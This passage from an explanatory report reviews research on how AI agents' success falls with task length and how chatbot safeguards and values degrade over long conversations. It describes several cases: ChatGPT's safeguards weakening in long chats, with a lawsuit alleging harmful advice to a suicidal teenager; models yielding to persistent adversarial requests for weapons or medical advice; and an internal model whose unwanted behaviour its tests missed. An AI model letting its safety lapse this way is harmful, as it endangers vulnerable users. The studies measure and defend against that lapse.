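| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
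| 25% | 20 hours | 39 hours |

The same headline figure could therefore imply a task limit of either 44 minutes or 15 minutes for a company that requires 95 percent success, as the contract reader's owners do.

Ord checked the constant-hazard idea against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.25, whereas a constant hazard predicts 0.32, and Ord judged the difference to be within the noise. The constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as the log-logistic curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two.

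A constant hazard fitted people's results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 6 percent success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, but that averaging over people of differing ability could also produce this pattern.

### Falling hazard

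In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{k}}$$

where $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ is the shape. The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1, rises during the task if $k$ is larger, and falls if it is smaller. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37.

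If the hazard falls over time, an agent is less reliable on short tasks, and more reliable on long ones, than it would be under a constant hazard with the same half-life. With a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours and a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, the 99 percent horizon is only about 30 seconds. But the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data almost equally well, and Ord notes that the 99 percent horizon from the fitted Weibull curve is a twentieth of the log-logistic figure. We can therefore infer very little from the data about how long a task an agent can complete 99 times out of 100.

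A mix of easy and hard tasks can make agents look less likely to fail the longer they work, even if they aren't. Ord had already described this explanation in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard within each task stays constant, but the average success rate falls by a smaller proportion with each extra hour of task length.

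| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average | Constant hazard from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 8% |

By eight hours, nearly all the successes are on easy tasks, which have a low hazard, so the hazard appears to have fallen if you look only at the averages.

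### What a single curve leaves open

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows how general this problem is. In Zhao's model, each task has a hidden difficulty $Z$, and the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$p = e^{-Z(t/s)^{k}}$$

The shape $k$ again describes how the hazard changes, now within a single task. Difficulty may vary between tasks in any way, as long as it varies in the same way at every length. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve of slope $\beta$ can arise from any $k$ of at least $\beta$, and from none below it. A slope of 0.8 could therefore come from a hazard that falls slightly ($k = 0.8$), stays constant ($k = 1$) or rises steeply ($k = 2$). All three can produce exactly the same curve, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't distinguish them.

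If the slope is above 1, only a rising hazard fits. The slope is at most 1 whenever the 80 percent horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio is well below a quarter, so its curve doesn't show whether the hazard rises or falls.

Repeated runs of the same task supply some of the missing information. If the runs are independent, the chance that two both succeed is

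$$p^2 = e^{-2Z(t/s)^{k}} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^{k}}$$

which is also the chance of completing one task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice is exactly as hard as succeeding once on a task of double the length. With $k = 2$, it is only as hard as a task 1.41 times as long. For the agent with a 10-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, the three cases now differ.

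| Hazard within a task | One run of a 10-hour task succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling ($k = 0.8$) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant ($k = 1$) | 50% | 36% |
| Rising ($k = 2$) | 50% | 43% |

A rising hazard can produce such a shallow curve only if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and in that case repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Real agents are quite consistent across runs. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent.

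Zhao then applied the method to METR's published runs, focusing on models with horizons of at least 100 minutes and comparing runs from different batches. In the original data set, the estimates for all five such models indicated a rising hazard, and their confidence intervals excluded a constant one. In the newer data set, this was true of three of the five models. When Zhao used only the newer tasks on which METR had timed people, and compared all runs, it was true of none of the ten models. No version of the analysis found significant evidence of a falling hazard.

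### The prefix assumption

These estimates describe what happens during a task only if a long task begins like a short one. An agent would have to be as likely to get through the first hour of a 10-hour task as to complete an equally difficult one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It could easily be false, since a longer task may start with longer instructions or a larger code base.

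METR's data can't show whether the assumption holds, because each task has one length and METR records success only at the end. Zhao proves that if lengthening a task never raises the chance of completing it, some model will always satisfy the assumption and fit the end-of-task results exactly, whatever happened in the early steps. To test the assumption, researchers need to use tasks that share the same beginning and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

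Zhao did this in four experiments, with the tests fixed in advance. The model received a starting number and two lists, $a$ and $b$, and had to calculate

$$x_k = a_k\,x_{k-1} + b_k$$

one step at a time. The 24-step task was simply the first 24 steps of the 48-step task. Each experiment used 100 new chains and ran each one eight times at each length. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The other experiments showed the same effect.

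| Experiment | Model | Steps in each version | Loss on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, two settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Separating the causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

The third experiment varied the length of the lists and the number of steps requested. Longer lists alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more steps lowered it by another 1.3 points, which could be chance, and a change in the wording offset some of the loss. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the decline, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect.

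So the prefix assumption failed. If long tasks are harder from the beginning, success falls faster with length, and an analyst who relies on end-of-task results will overestimate how steeply the hazard rises.

In these experiments, though, the hazard also rose within runs. If it had been constant or falling, a model's chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been at least the square of its chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was on average about 50 percentage points below that square. This comparison uses two checkpoints in the same runs, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption. It shows that the hazard rose for at least some chains, but not necessarily most.

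These results make it hard to take the assumption for granted, but they don't show that METR's tasks violate it, because both models are small and the task is arithmetic without tools. Evaluators who already repeat their runs could test the assumption with fairly little extra work by adding checkpoints and building some tasks in two lengths.

### Ten models on short and long tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would need and ran each one three times with each of two kinds of agent software, for 23,392 runs in total. The table shows results for the simpler software. The first row gives the percentage of runs that fully succeeded, and the other rows give partial credit from 0 to 1.

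| | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, full success | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

As tasks got longer, scores halved in software engineering but hardly changed in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person about as long. The number of actions may therefore be a better measure of task length than human time, at least for comparing different kinds of work.

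The models also declined at different rates. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 94.9 percent, but fell to 66.7 percent on the longest. Kimi K2.5 fell less, from 93.9 percent to 79.8 percent, so a buyer who compared the two only on short tasks would have seen almost no difference.

Whether an agent's success falls faster than a constant hazard would predict depends on how one measures task length. Khanal and colleagues argue that it does fall faster. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8 percent of the shortest tasks and 22.2 percent of tasks that take a human 30 to 120 minutes. Khanal and colleagues treat the longer tasks as about four times as long as the shortest, which gives a prediction of 33 percent. But 30 minutes is at least six times as long as any task in the shortest group. A constant hazard per minute of human time would therefore predict 19 percent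 or less, and the model did slightly better than that.

Their data on early failures are more relevant to the prefix assumption. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first subtask in 1 percent of runs on the shortest tasks and 25 percent on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 2 and 11 percent. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to mistakes that lead to further mistakes, but that can't explain much of a failure in the first subtask. It seems more likely that the long tasks were harder from the start, as Zhao's were. However, the first subtasks differed from task to task, so this isn't a clean test.

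### Counting steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* measures task length in steps rather than human time. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks. In three of them, the model tracks account balances, a changing variable or edits to a short piece of text. In the fourth, an agent uses a search tool to follow a chain of links and can't see the next link until it has inspected the current one. The table shows how often four of the models reached the end of the chain.

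| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

These models are much older and weaker than the best of 2026, so the lengths at which they failed are mostly of historical interest. The samples are also small. Every success rate on this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per figure. With 15 runs, a success rate of 13 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 38 percent.

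If the chance of failure is the same at every step, the chance of success after $H$ steps is $r^H$, where $r$ is the chance of getting each step right. This geometric form fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, and a threshold fitted best in the other eight. However, results on the chain task show that this count isn't enough to establish a constant chance of failure. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 13 percent of the time at 16 steps, which implies 88 percent success per step and 60 percent at four steps, but it succeeded every time at four steps. A chance of failure per step that rises with length would fit Qwen2.5-72B's results better.

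*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and treats this as a rising hazard. Hazard is the chance that a run fails at a given step if it has not failed already. But the agents rarely recovered after an error, so many of the later steps came from runs that had already failed, and accuracy would have fallen even if the hazard had been constant.

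The experiment also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text. In the ordinary version, the model received one instruction per turn and could see the whole history. Each time the number of steps doubled, its odds of success fell by about 36 percent. When the researcher shortened the history and kept the number of steps the same, the odds fell by about 50 percent. Putting all the instructions into a single prompt lowered success overall but didn't significantly change the rate of decline.

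This is good evidence that cutting an agent's history can backfire, but weaker evidence that length itself does no harm, because the shortened history also lost information the agent might have needed. Zhao's longer lists did harm even though the number of requested steps stayed the same. Zhao also shortened a task successfully. When Qwen3-8B restarted at step 25 with the correct value from step 24, its error rate on the second half returned to about that of a short task. This may have worked where cutting the history failed because Zhao supplied a value known to be correct, which in practice someone would have to check.

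## Do safeguards and values hold for as long as ability does?

A chatbot can stay fluent and well informed through a long conversation while becoming less careful. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

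The statement came shortly after Maria and Matt Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, they allege that over months of conversations ChatGPT gave him harmful advice and discouraged him from confiding in them.

A request may look harmless by itself but worrying after earlier signs of distress, so a model has to connect the two. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that new training improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so the 50 percent could mean a rise from 20 percent to 30 or from 60 to 90.

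A long conversation can therefore help as well as harm, because it contains more evidence about the user. When a tester posing as a teenager said that nothing brought them joy, Anthropic's Claude linked this to earlier signs of distress and asked directly about self-harm, according to the non-profit Common Sense Media.

### Two envelopes in one conversation

Ability and safety each have a threshold, and as in Shakhovska and colleagues' competence envelope, whichever falls below its threshold first sets the limit. Safety may do so first even if both decline equally fast, because people usually set its threshold higher. For example, suppose the chance of a competent reply and the chance of a safe one both start at 99.95 percent and fall by 0.01 percentage points per reply. Ability would stay above a threshold of 95 percent for about 495 replies, but safety would stay above a threshold of 99.9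 percent for only about five.

Ability and safety can also move in opposite directions between versions of a model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 Instant on all four health tests, and the score on the test designed around clinicians' work rose from 38.4 to 54.0. But Sol did significantly worse in simulated long conversations about self-harm. These conversations were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI saw no decline when it tried the model online.

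That test measures the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. Even when that share is high, many conversations can contain a failure. If 98 percent of messages comply and failures are independent, about 64 percent of conversations with 50 replies contain at least one failure.

OpenAI had a similar problem with an internal model it built to work alone for very long periods. The model was capable enough to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry, but OpenAI also observed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. It paused access to the model while it strengthened the safeguards.

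### Loss of ability or loss of consistency

Ability can suffer in conversation too. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on tasks including programming, arithmetic and summarising. Each model did the same tasks twice, once with the whole instruction given at the start and once with a simulated user revealing it piece by piece. The user might ask how long a job would take, for example, and only later mention the rate of work. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, the models kept 95 percent of their performance with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

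A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do some tasks, or that it still can but succeeds less often. To distinguish these possibilities, Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times. They took the 90th percentile of the scores as the model's aptitude and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its unreliability. Aptitude fell by 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent, so they attribute most of the loss to inconsistency.

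Their definitions favour that conclusion on the four kinds of task they marked as simply right or wrong. A model that solves a task in only two of ten runs still has a 90th-percentile score of 100, so if it used to solve the task every time, the whole decline counts as unreliability. The models could still do many of these tasks sometimes, but a user who asks once would notice a large loss.

Dividing an instruction into just two pieces was also enough to cause the loss in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers tested 31 instructions divided into two to eight pieces, and using more pieces made little further difference. Models tended to guess at the missing details, give a full answer too soon and then stick to it. Restating everything at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, compared with 93 when it had the full instruction from the start.

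Newer models have improved somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average drop shrank to 33 percent in a later test by Laban's team, and that some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

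### Safety at every turn

Laban and colleagues measured how well models did ordinary tasks. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured whether three open models stayed safe when a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful request. The study used two requests, one about specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A separate model judged every reply. The table gives the share of safe replies, with the medical request first in each cell.

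| Model | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90%, 100% | 46%, 55% | 28%, 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100%, 100% | 43%, 61% | 22%, 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85%, 100% | 38%, 52% | 15%, 36% |

The average fell by 47 percentage points over five further replies and by only 19 over the next 45. A test that stopped at the first reply would have found nearly all of these models' behaviour acceptable.

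Salmani and Lewis caution that they did not isolate the number of turns as the cause. The user's messages and the model's own concessions accumulate as a conversation gets longer, and any of the three could matter. The judging model may also have become stricter as it read more of a hostile conversation. The experiment used two requests, which is too few to estimate how common the problem is, and it didn't measure whether the models remained capable.

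Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *SaFeR-Steer* by scoring safety and helpfulness separately. They tested versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts text and images, on single questions and on conversations of up to ten turns. The TIS and SPA-VL versions learned safety from single questions, while the SaFeR-Steer version learned it from conversations.

| Version | Safety: single question | Safety: conversation | Helpfulness: single question | Helpfulness: conversation |
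|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| TIS | 83% | 37% | 74% | 33% |
| SPA-VL | 77% | 37% | 67% | 53% |
| SaFeR-Steer | 88% | 65% | 77% | 72% |

Safety fell proportionally more than helpfulness in three of the four versions, but in TIS both fell by 55 percent. The comparison is imperfect because a conversation needed an average of 2.8 to pass on safety but only 2.5 on helpfulness, while a single reply needed the top score of 3 on both. Helpfulness may have fallen less partly because of that lower pass mark.

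### Drifting values

Testers can usually agree which of two replies is worse when judging safety, but not when judging many values. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied two pairs of opposing values: universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power, and self-direction against security. They followed three open models through ten-turn conversations about dilemmas. At each turn, a linear probe (a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity) estimated how strongly the model expressed each value.

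The table shows how far the balance moved between the first and last turns when nobody instructed either side to favour a value. The units are standard deviations of the probe's scores.

| Model | Towards universalism, away from power | Towards self-direction, away from security |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.97 | −0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.51 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.01 | +0.50 |

The shifts had no common direction, and one model hardly moved on one pair. Liscio and colleagues then told the models to favour one value while a simulated user argued for the other. All three models initially leaned towards universalism and self-direction, and whichever side matched this leaning, the instruction or the user, often won. Instructions that seemed to work in the first few turns often lost their effect or had the opposite effect later. Llama-3.1-70B, told to favour power, moved 1.53 units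 towards universalism by the last turn.

Directly altering the model's internal activity gave steadier results, but in some cases made its replies less coherent. An intervention that preserves a model's values can therefore narrow the range of conditions in which it performs well.

The probe is imprecise. Its scores correlated at about 0.65 with the labels in its test data, and they may partly reflect the conversation's topic. Not every shift is a deterioration, since a user might reasonably want either value. Testers can define an envelope for values only after someone has decided what balance the model should keep.

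### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a bounded level. At each turn, they compared a model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In one task, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user asked for changes that broke them. In others, models played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence went up and down over eight to ten turns but showed no sustained growth.

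To estimate where it would settle, they fitted

$$D_{t+1}-D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative, divergence tends toward $-a/b$, whether it starts above or below that level. Reminding models of their goal lowered average divergence by 6 to 12 percent in the customer simulations. On the rewriting task, however, the estimated level for Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

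A negative $b$ is weak evidence that anything pulls the model back. Pure noise around a fixed level gives a $b$ of −1, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one, and the estimate for Llama-3.1-70B was −1.05. With as much noise as this model showed, a divergence that rose slowly, by 1 every turn, would still give a $b$ of roughly −0.8, and the formula would return a settling level that didn't exist. The published correlations suggest that each fit used only seven turn-to-turn changes.

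One of the fits contradicts the theory. A deviation from the settling level is multiplied by $1+b$ at each turn, so it shrinks only if $b$ is between −2 and 0. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, $b$ was −2.44, which would make deviations swing back and forth and grow each turn. The measure can also miss drift that the two models share, because GPT-4.1 was given the same conversation. Dongre and colleagues tested no safety-critical tasks, so their results don't directly conflict with Salmani and Lewis's.

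Salmani and Lewis's safety averages of 96, 49 and 31 percent at the 1st, 6th and 51st replies are consistent with safety either levelling off at about 31 percent or continuing to fall by 0.4 of a point per reply after the sixth. At the 101st reply, safety would be about 31 percent if it levelled off and about 10 percent if it kept falling. Salmani and Lewis report a further decline near the end of their conversations, which counts somewhat against levelling off.

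To tell the two apart, testers need conversations that continue well beyond the point where the curve seems to flatten. They should follow the same conversations throughout, because those that last longer may differ from the rest. To distinguish a safe-response rate of 30 percent from one of 25 percent, they need about 1,250 conversations at each of two lengths.

A stronger test would start some conversations from a good history and others from a bad one. If the rate of safe replies tends to settle at a particular level, both groups should move towards it. Even then, a model that settles at 31 percent safe replies is far outside any sensible envelope.

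### Survival curves

A low but steady failure rate can also be unacceptable over a long conversation because, as *TRACE* (2026) points out, small risks at each turn accumulate. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, measures this accumulation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied it to nine models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight challenges to their answer. If $h(u)$ is the hazard at turn $u$, the share of conversations that get past turn $t$ without a failure is

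$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\big(1-h(u)\big)$$

The method can include conversations that end before anything goes wrong. Here is an invented example with 100 conversations.

| Turn | Conversations still going without a failure | First failures | End safely after this turn | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 16 | 96% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 12 | 86% |
| 3 | 60 | 3 | 17 | 82% |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | – | 78% |

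The survival estimate of the safety rate is 78 percent. Simply counting the 17 failures in 100 conversations gives 83 percent, which is too high because 45 conversations ended before turn four. The survival estimate accounts for these early endings, but it assumes that those conversations would have fared like the others. That assumption may not hold for real users, for instance if people in distress talk for longer.

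Hu and colleagues drew such curves for safety. A conversation failed at the first turn that scored below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Their conversation-trained models went longer before failing than the original models on all five sets of test conversations.

The hazard can change a lot from one turn to the next. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they planned to treat themselves for a medical problem. Of the 2,915 that began with a safe reply, 54 percent had an unsafe one at the second turn. Of those with safe replies at both of the first two turns, 17 percent had an unsafe one at the third. As with agents' tasks, this drop may only mean that the conversations most likely to fail had already failed.

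The risk that a model fails can rise again after it has fallen. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to resist eating something during a simulated wait of about 20 minutes. Some models mostly gave in during the first few minutes. For others, including Llama-3.1-8B, the risk of giving in peaked early and rose again after minute 14, which a ten-minute test would have missed.

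### What to record

Testers should record the turn at which behaviour first declines, but they may have to give a range. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), when at least two annotators agreed that a conversation contained risk, they agreed on the turn where it began only 61 percent of the time.

They should also record the level that behaviour reaches, both as the share of replies that fail and as the share of conversations with any failure. To compare safety with ability, they could copy the conversation at chosen turns and give one copy a safety question and another an ordinary task, so that neither affects the rest of the original conversation.

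A survival curve stops following a conversation at its first failure, so testers have to record recovery separately. In *TAF-MED*, 20 percent of the conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one. Models changed a program over eight turns in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026). In 40 to 73 percent of tasks, they broke something that had previously worked, and they seldom repaired it in later turns. In *MIRAGE* (2026), two small models partly recovered after software condensed a long conversation history, but a larger one continued to decline.

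Steps that restore a model's ability may not restore its safety. Laban's team recommends asking the model to summarise the user's requests and then starting a new conversation from the summary, according to The Decoder. This may restore accuracy, but the summary could leave out signs of distress that should make the model careful. OpenAI addresses this by having a specially trained model write short safety notes, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations when there is a serious concern. In its tests, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy.

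## Can the edge be predicted without crossing it?

A company would like to know whether its contract reader can handle 300-page leases before a customer sends one. Engineers who test aircraft for flutter predict the limit by tracking a damping value as it falls towards zero. AI testers have no equivalent measure, but researchers have tried several substitutes. Some rate how demanding a task is and compare the rating with what the system has managed on other tasks. Others extrapolate from failures too unlikely to have happened yet, and others monitor a system in use for signs of trouble.

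These methods forecast whether an answer will be right, which can be easier than forecasting the answer itself. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues point out that a passenger needs to know whether a self-driving car will arrive safely, not every turn it will make. A system can be predictable and still perform badly, as a program does if it sends every complaint to the wrong department.

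### Rating the task

In *Not a Number* (2022), Burnell, Burden and colleagues reanalysed a competition in which AI agents looked for rewards in a simulated arena. They took 99 of the simplest tasks, which 68 agents had attempted, and labelled each with the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind, all of which should affect difficulty. They also recorded two features that should not, the reward's colour and whether it was on the left or the right. Then they plotted each agent's success rate on a grid of size and distance.

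Two agents with similar overall success rates had very different patterns of success across reward sizes and distances. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, so its limits were easy to predict. Sparklemotion's successes followed no clear pattern of size or distance, but it was fairly good at reaching rewards on its left and bad at reaching those on its right. Side made almost no difference to the agents as a group.

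A simple model fitted to such results can forecast an agent's success at combinations of size and distance. But someone has to think of the features, and features chosen for an arena are no use for contracts.

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) replaced such features with 18 general scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard test sets), and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. The rated collection is called ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

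To find a system's ability on one scale, the researchers group questions by their rating on that scale and leave out any with a higher rating on another. They fit a falling curve to the success rates, and the system's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is rated 2 and 1 on those scales, and the model gets 90.5 percent of the set right. On the hard part of OlymMATH, where ratings are around 4 and sometimes 5, it gets 13.3 percent right.

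An ability score marks where performance falls to 50 percent, so it doesn't show where performance falls below 95 percent. To predict whether a system will succeed on an individual question, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model, called an assessor. Its inputs are the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They tested assessors for 15 language models, first on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks and whole benchmarks left out of the training data.

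| Questions | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration error is the average gap between forecast and actual success rates, in percentage points. A language model trained to make the same forecasts from the text of the questions matched the ratings on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks.

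The fall in AUROC from 0.84 to 0.75 can nearly halve the share of questions a model's owner can accept. Suppose the model is right 84 percent of the time, and the owner wants it to be right on an average of 95 percent of the questions accepted. If the scores behind the assessor's forecasts follow two bell curves of equal width, one for successes and one for failures, an AUROC of 0.84 lets the owner accept about 63 percent of questions, while an AUROC of 0.75 allows about 34 percent.

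In a 2025 preprint of the same work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues report that forecasts for reasoning models worsened most on new benchmarks, with AUROC falling by 0.05 to 0.11. They attribute this to the data, because the 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands uncovered and few questions are hard enough to make the best models fail consistently. That is a serious gap for anyone looking for the edge of a strong model. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, which is old by 2026 standards. The current scales also don't cover tasks that involve navigation, robots or images.

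*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) ranks pairings of a language model and an assessor by the share of questions the assessor must reject to keep errors among the accepted ones below a chosen limit. Suppose an assessor for the contract reader uses the pass rate for each combination of length and scan quality. It has to reject 15 percent of contracts to keep errors to 2 percent of those it accepts, and half of contracts to keep errors to 1 percent. A slightly less accurate model could score better if its errors were easier to predict.

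*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) used ADeLe's ratings to train predictors that estimate risk before the model answers. All these methods can miss a condition that the ratings don't describe, such as handwritten amendments.

### Errors on easy tasks

Demand ratings would be most useful if every system had a range of easy tasks that it never got wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such a range in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing information, and rated each question's difficulty by how often people would expect an average person to fail it. Each result is an average over 15 wordings of the request.

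Success fell as difficulty rose, but almost no model was fully reliable even on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent on these questions in any of the five areas, after allowing for guesses in science. The one exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on easy science questions. It improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The researchers also describe models that could add 50-digit numbers but might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92".

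Those models date from 2020 to 2023, and the evidence about newer ones is less direct. In the ADeLe tests, GPT-4o scored between 95 and 99 percent on several benchmarks whose questions have low ratings on every scale. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, still failed some tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. The range in which models are at least 95 percent reliable therefore seems to have become much wider, but these results don't show a range in which they are 99.9 percent reliable. The results also don't use the 2024 study's measure of difficulty, so they don't show whether newer models fail on the questions people find easiest.

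### Extrapolating rare failures

Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size will probably contain none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes an attempt to predict them from differences between queries. If a model's answer to a query varies each time, the query has some probability $p$, such as one in a million, of producing a given bad answer. Testers can estimate $p$ by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

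The method looks only at the queries with the largest values of $p$. It converts each one to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and assumes that among the highest scores, the share of queries with a score above $\psi$ falls exponentially:

$$P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx e^{-(a\psi + b)}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of that share. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, gives some reason to expect this shape. The worst of $n$ queries should have a score that about one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting the share to $1/n$ and solving gives

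$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx K\,n^{-1/a}$$

where $K$ is another constant. So each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln p_{\max}$ by the same fraction. In the invented example below, testers have measured the first two rows, which give a fraction of two thirds, and the formula supplies the rest.

| Number of queries | $-\ln p_{\max}$ | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
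| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

If the testers had asked each of the first 1,000 queries once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. The changing condition here is the amount of use, and the edge is the number of queries at which the worst of them is unacceptably risky.

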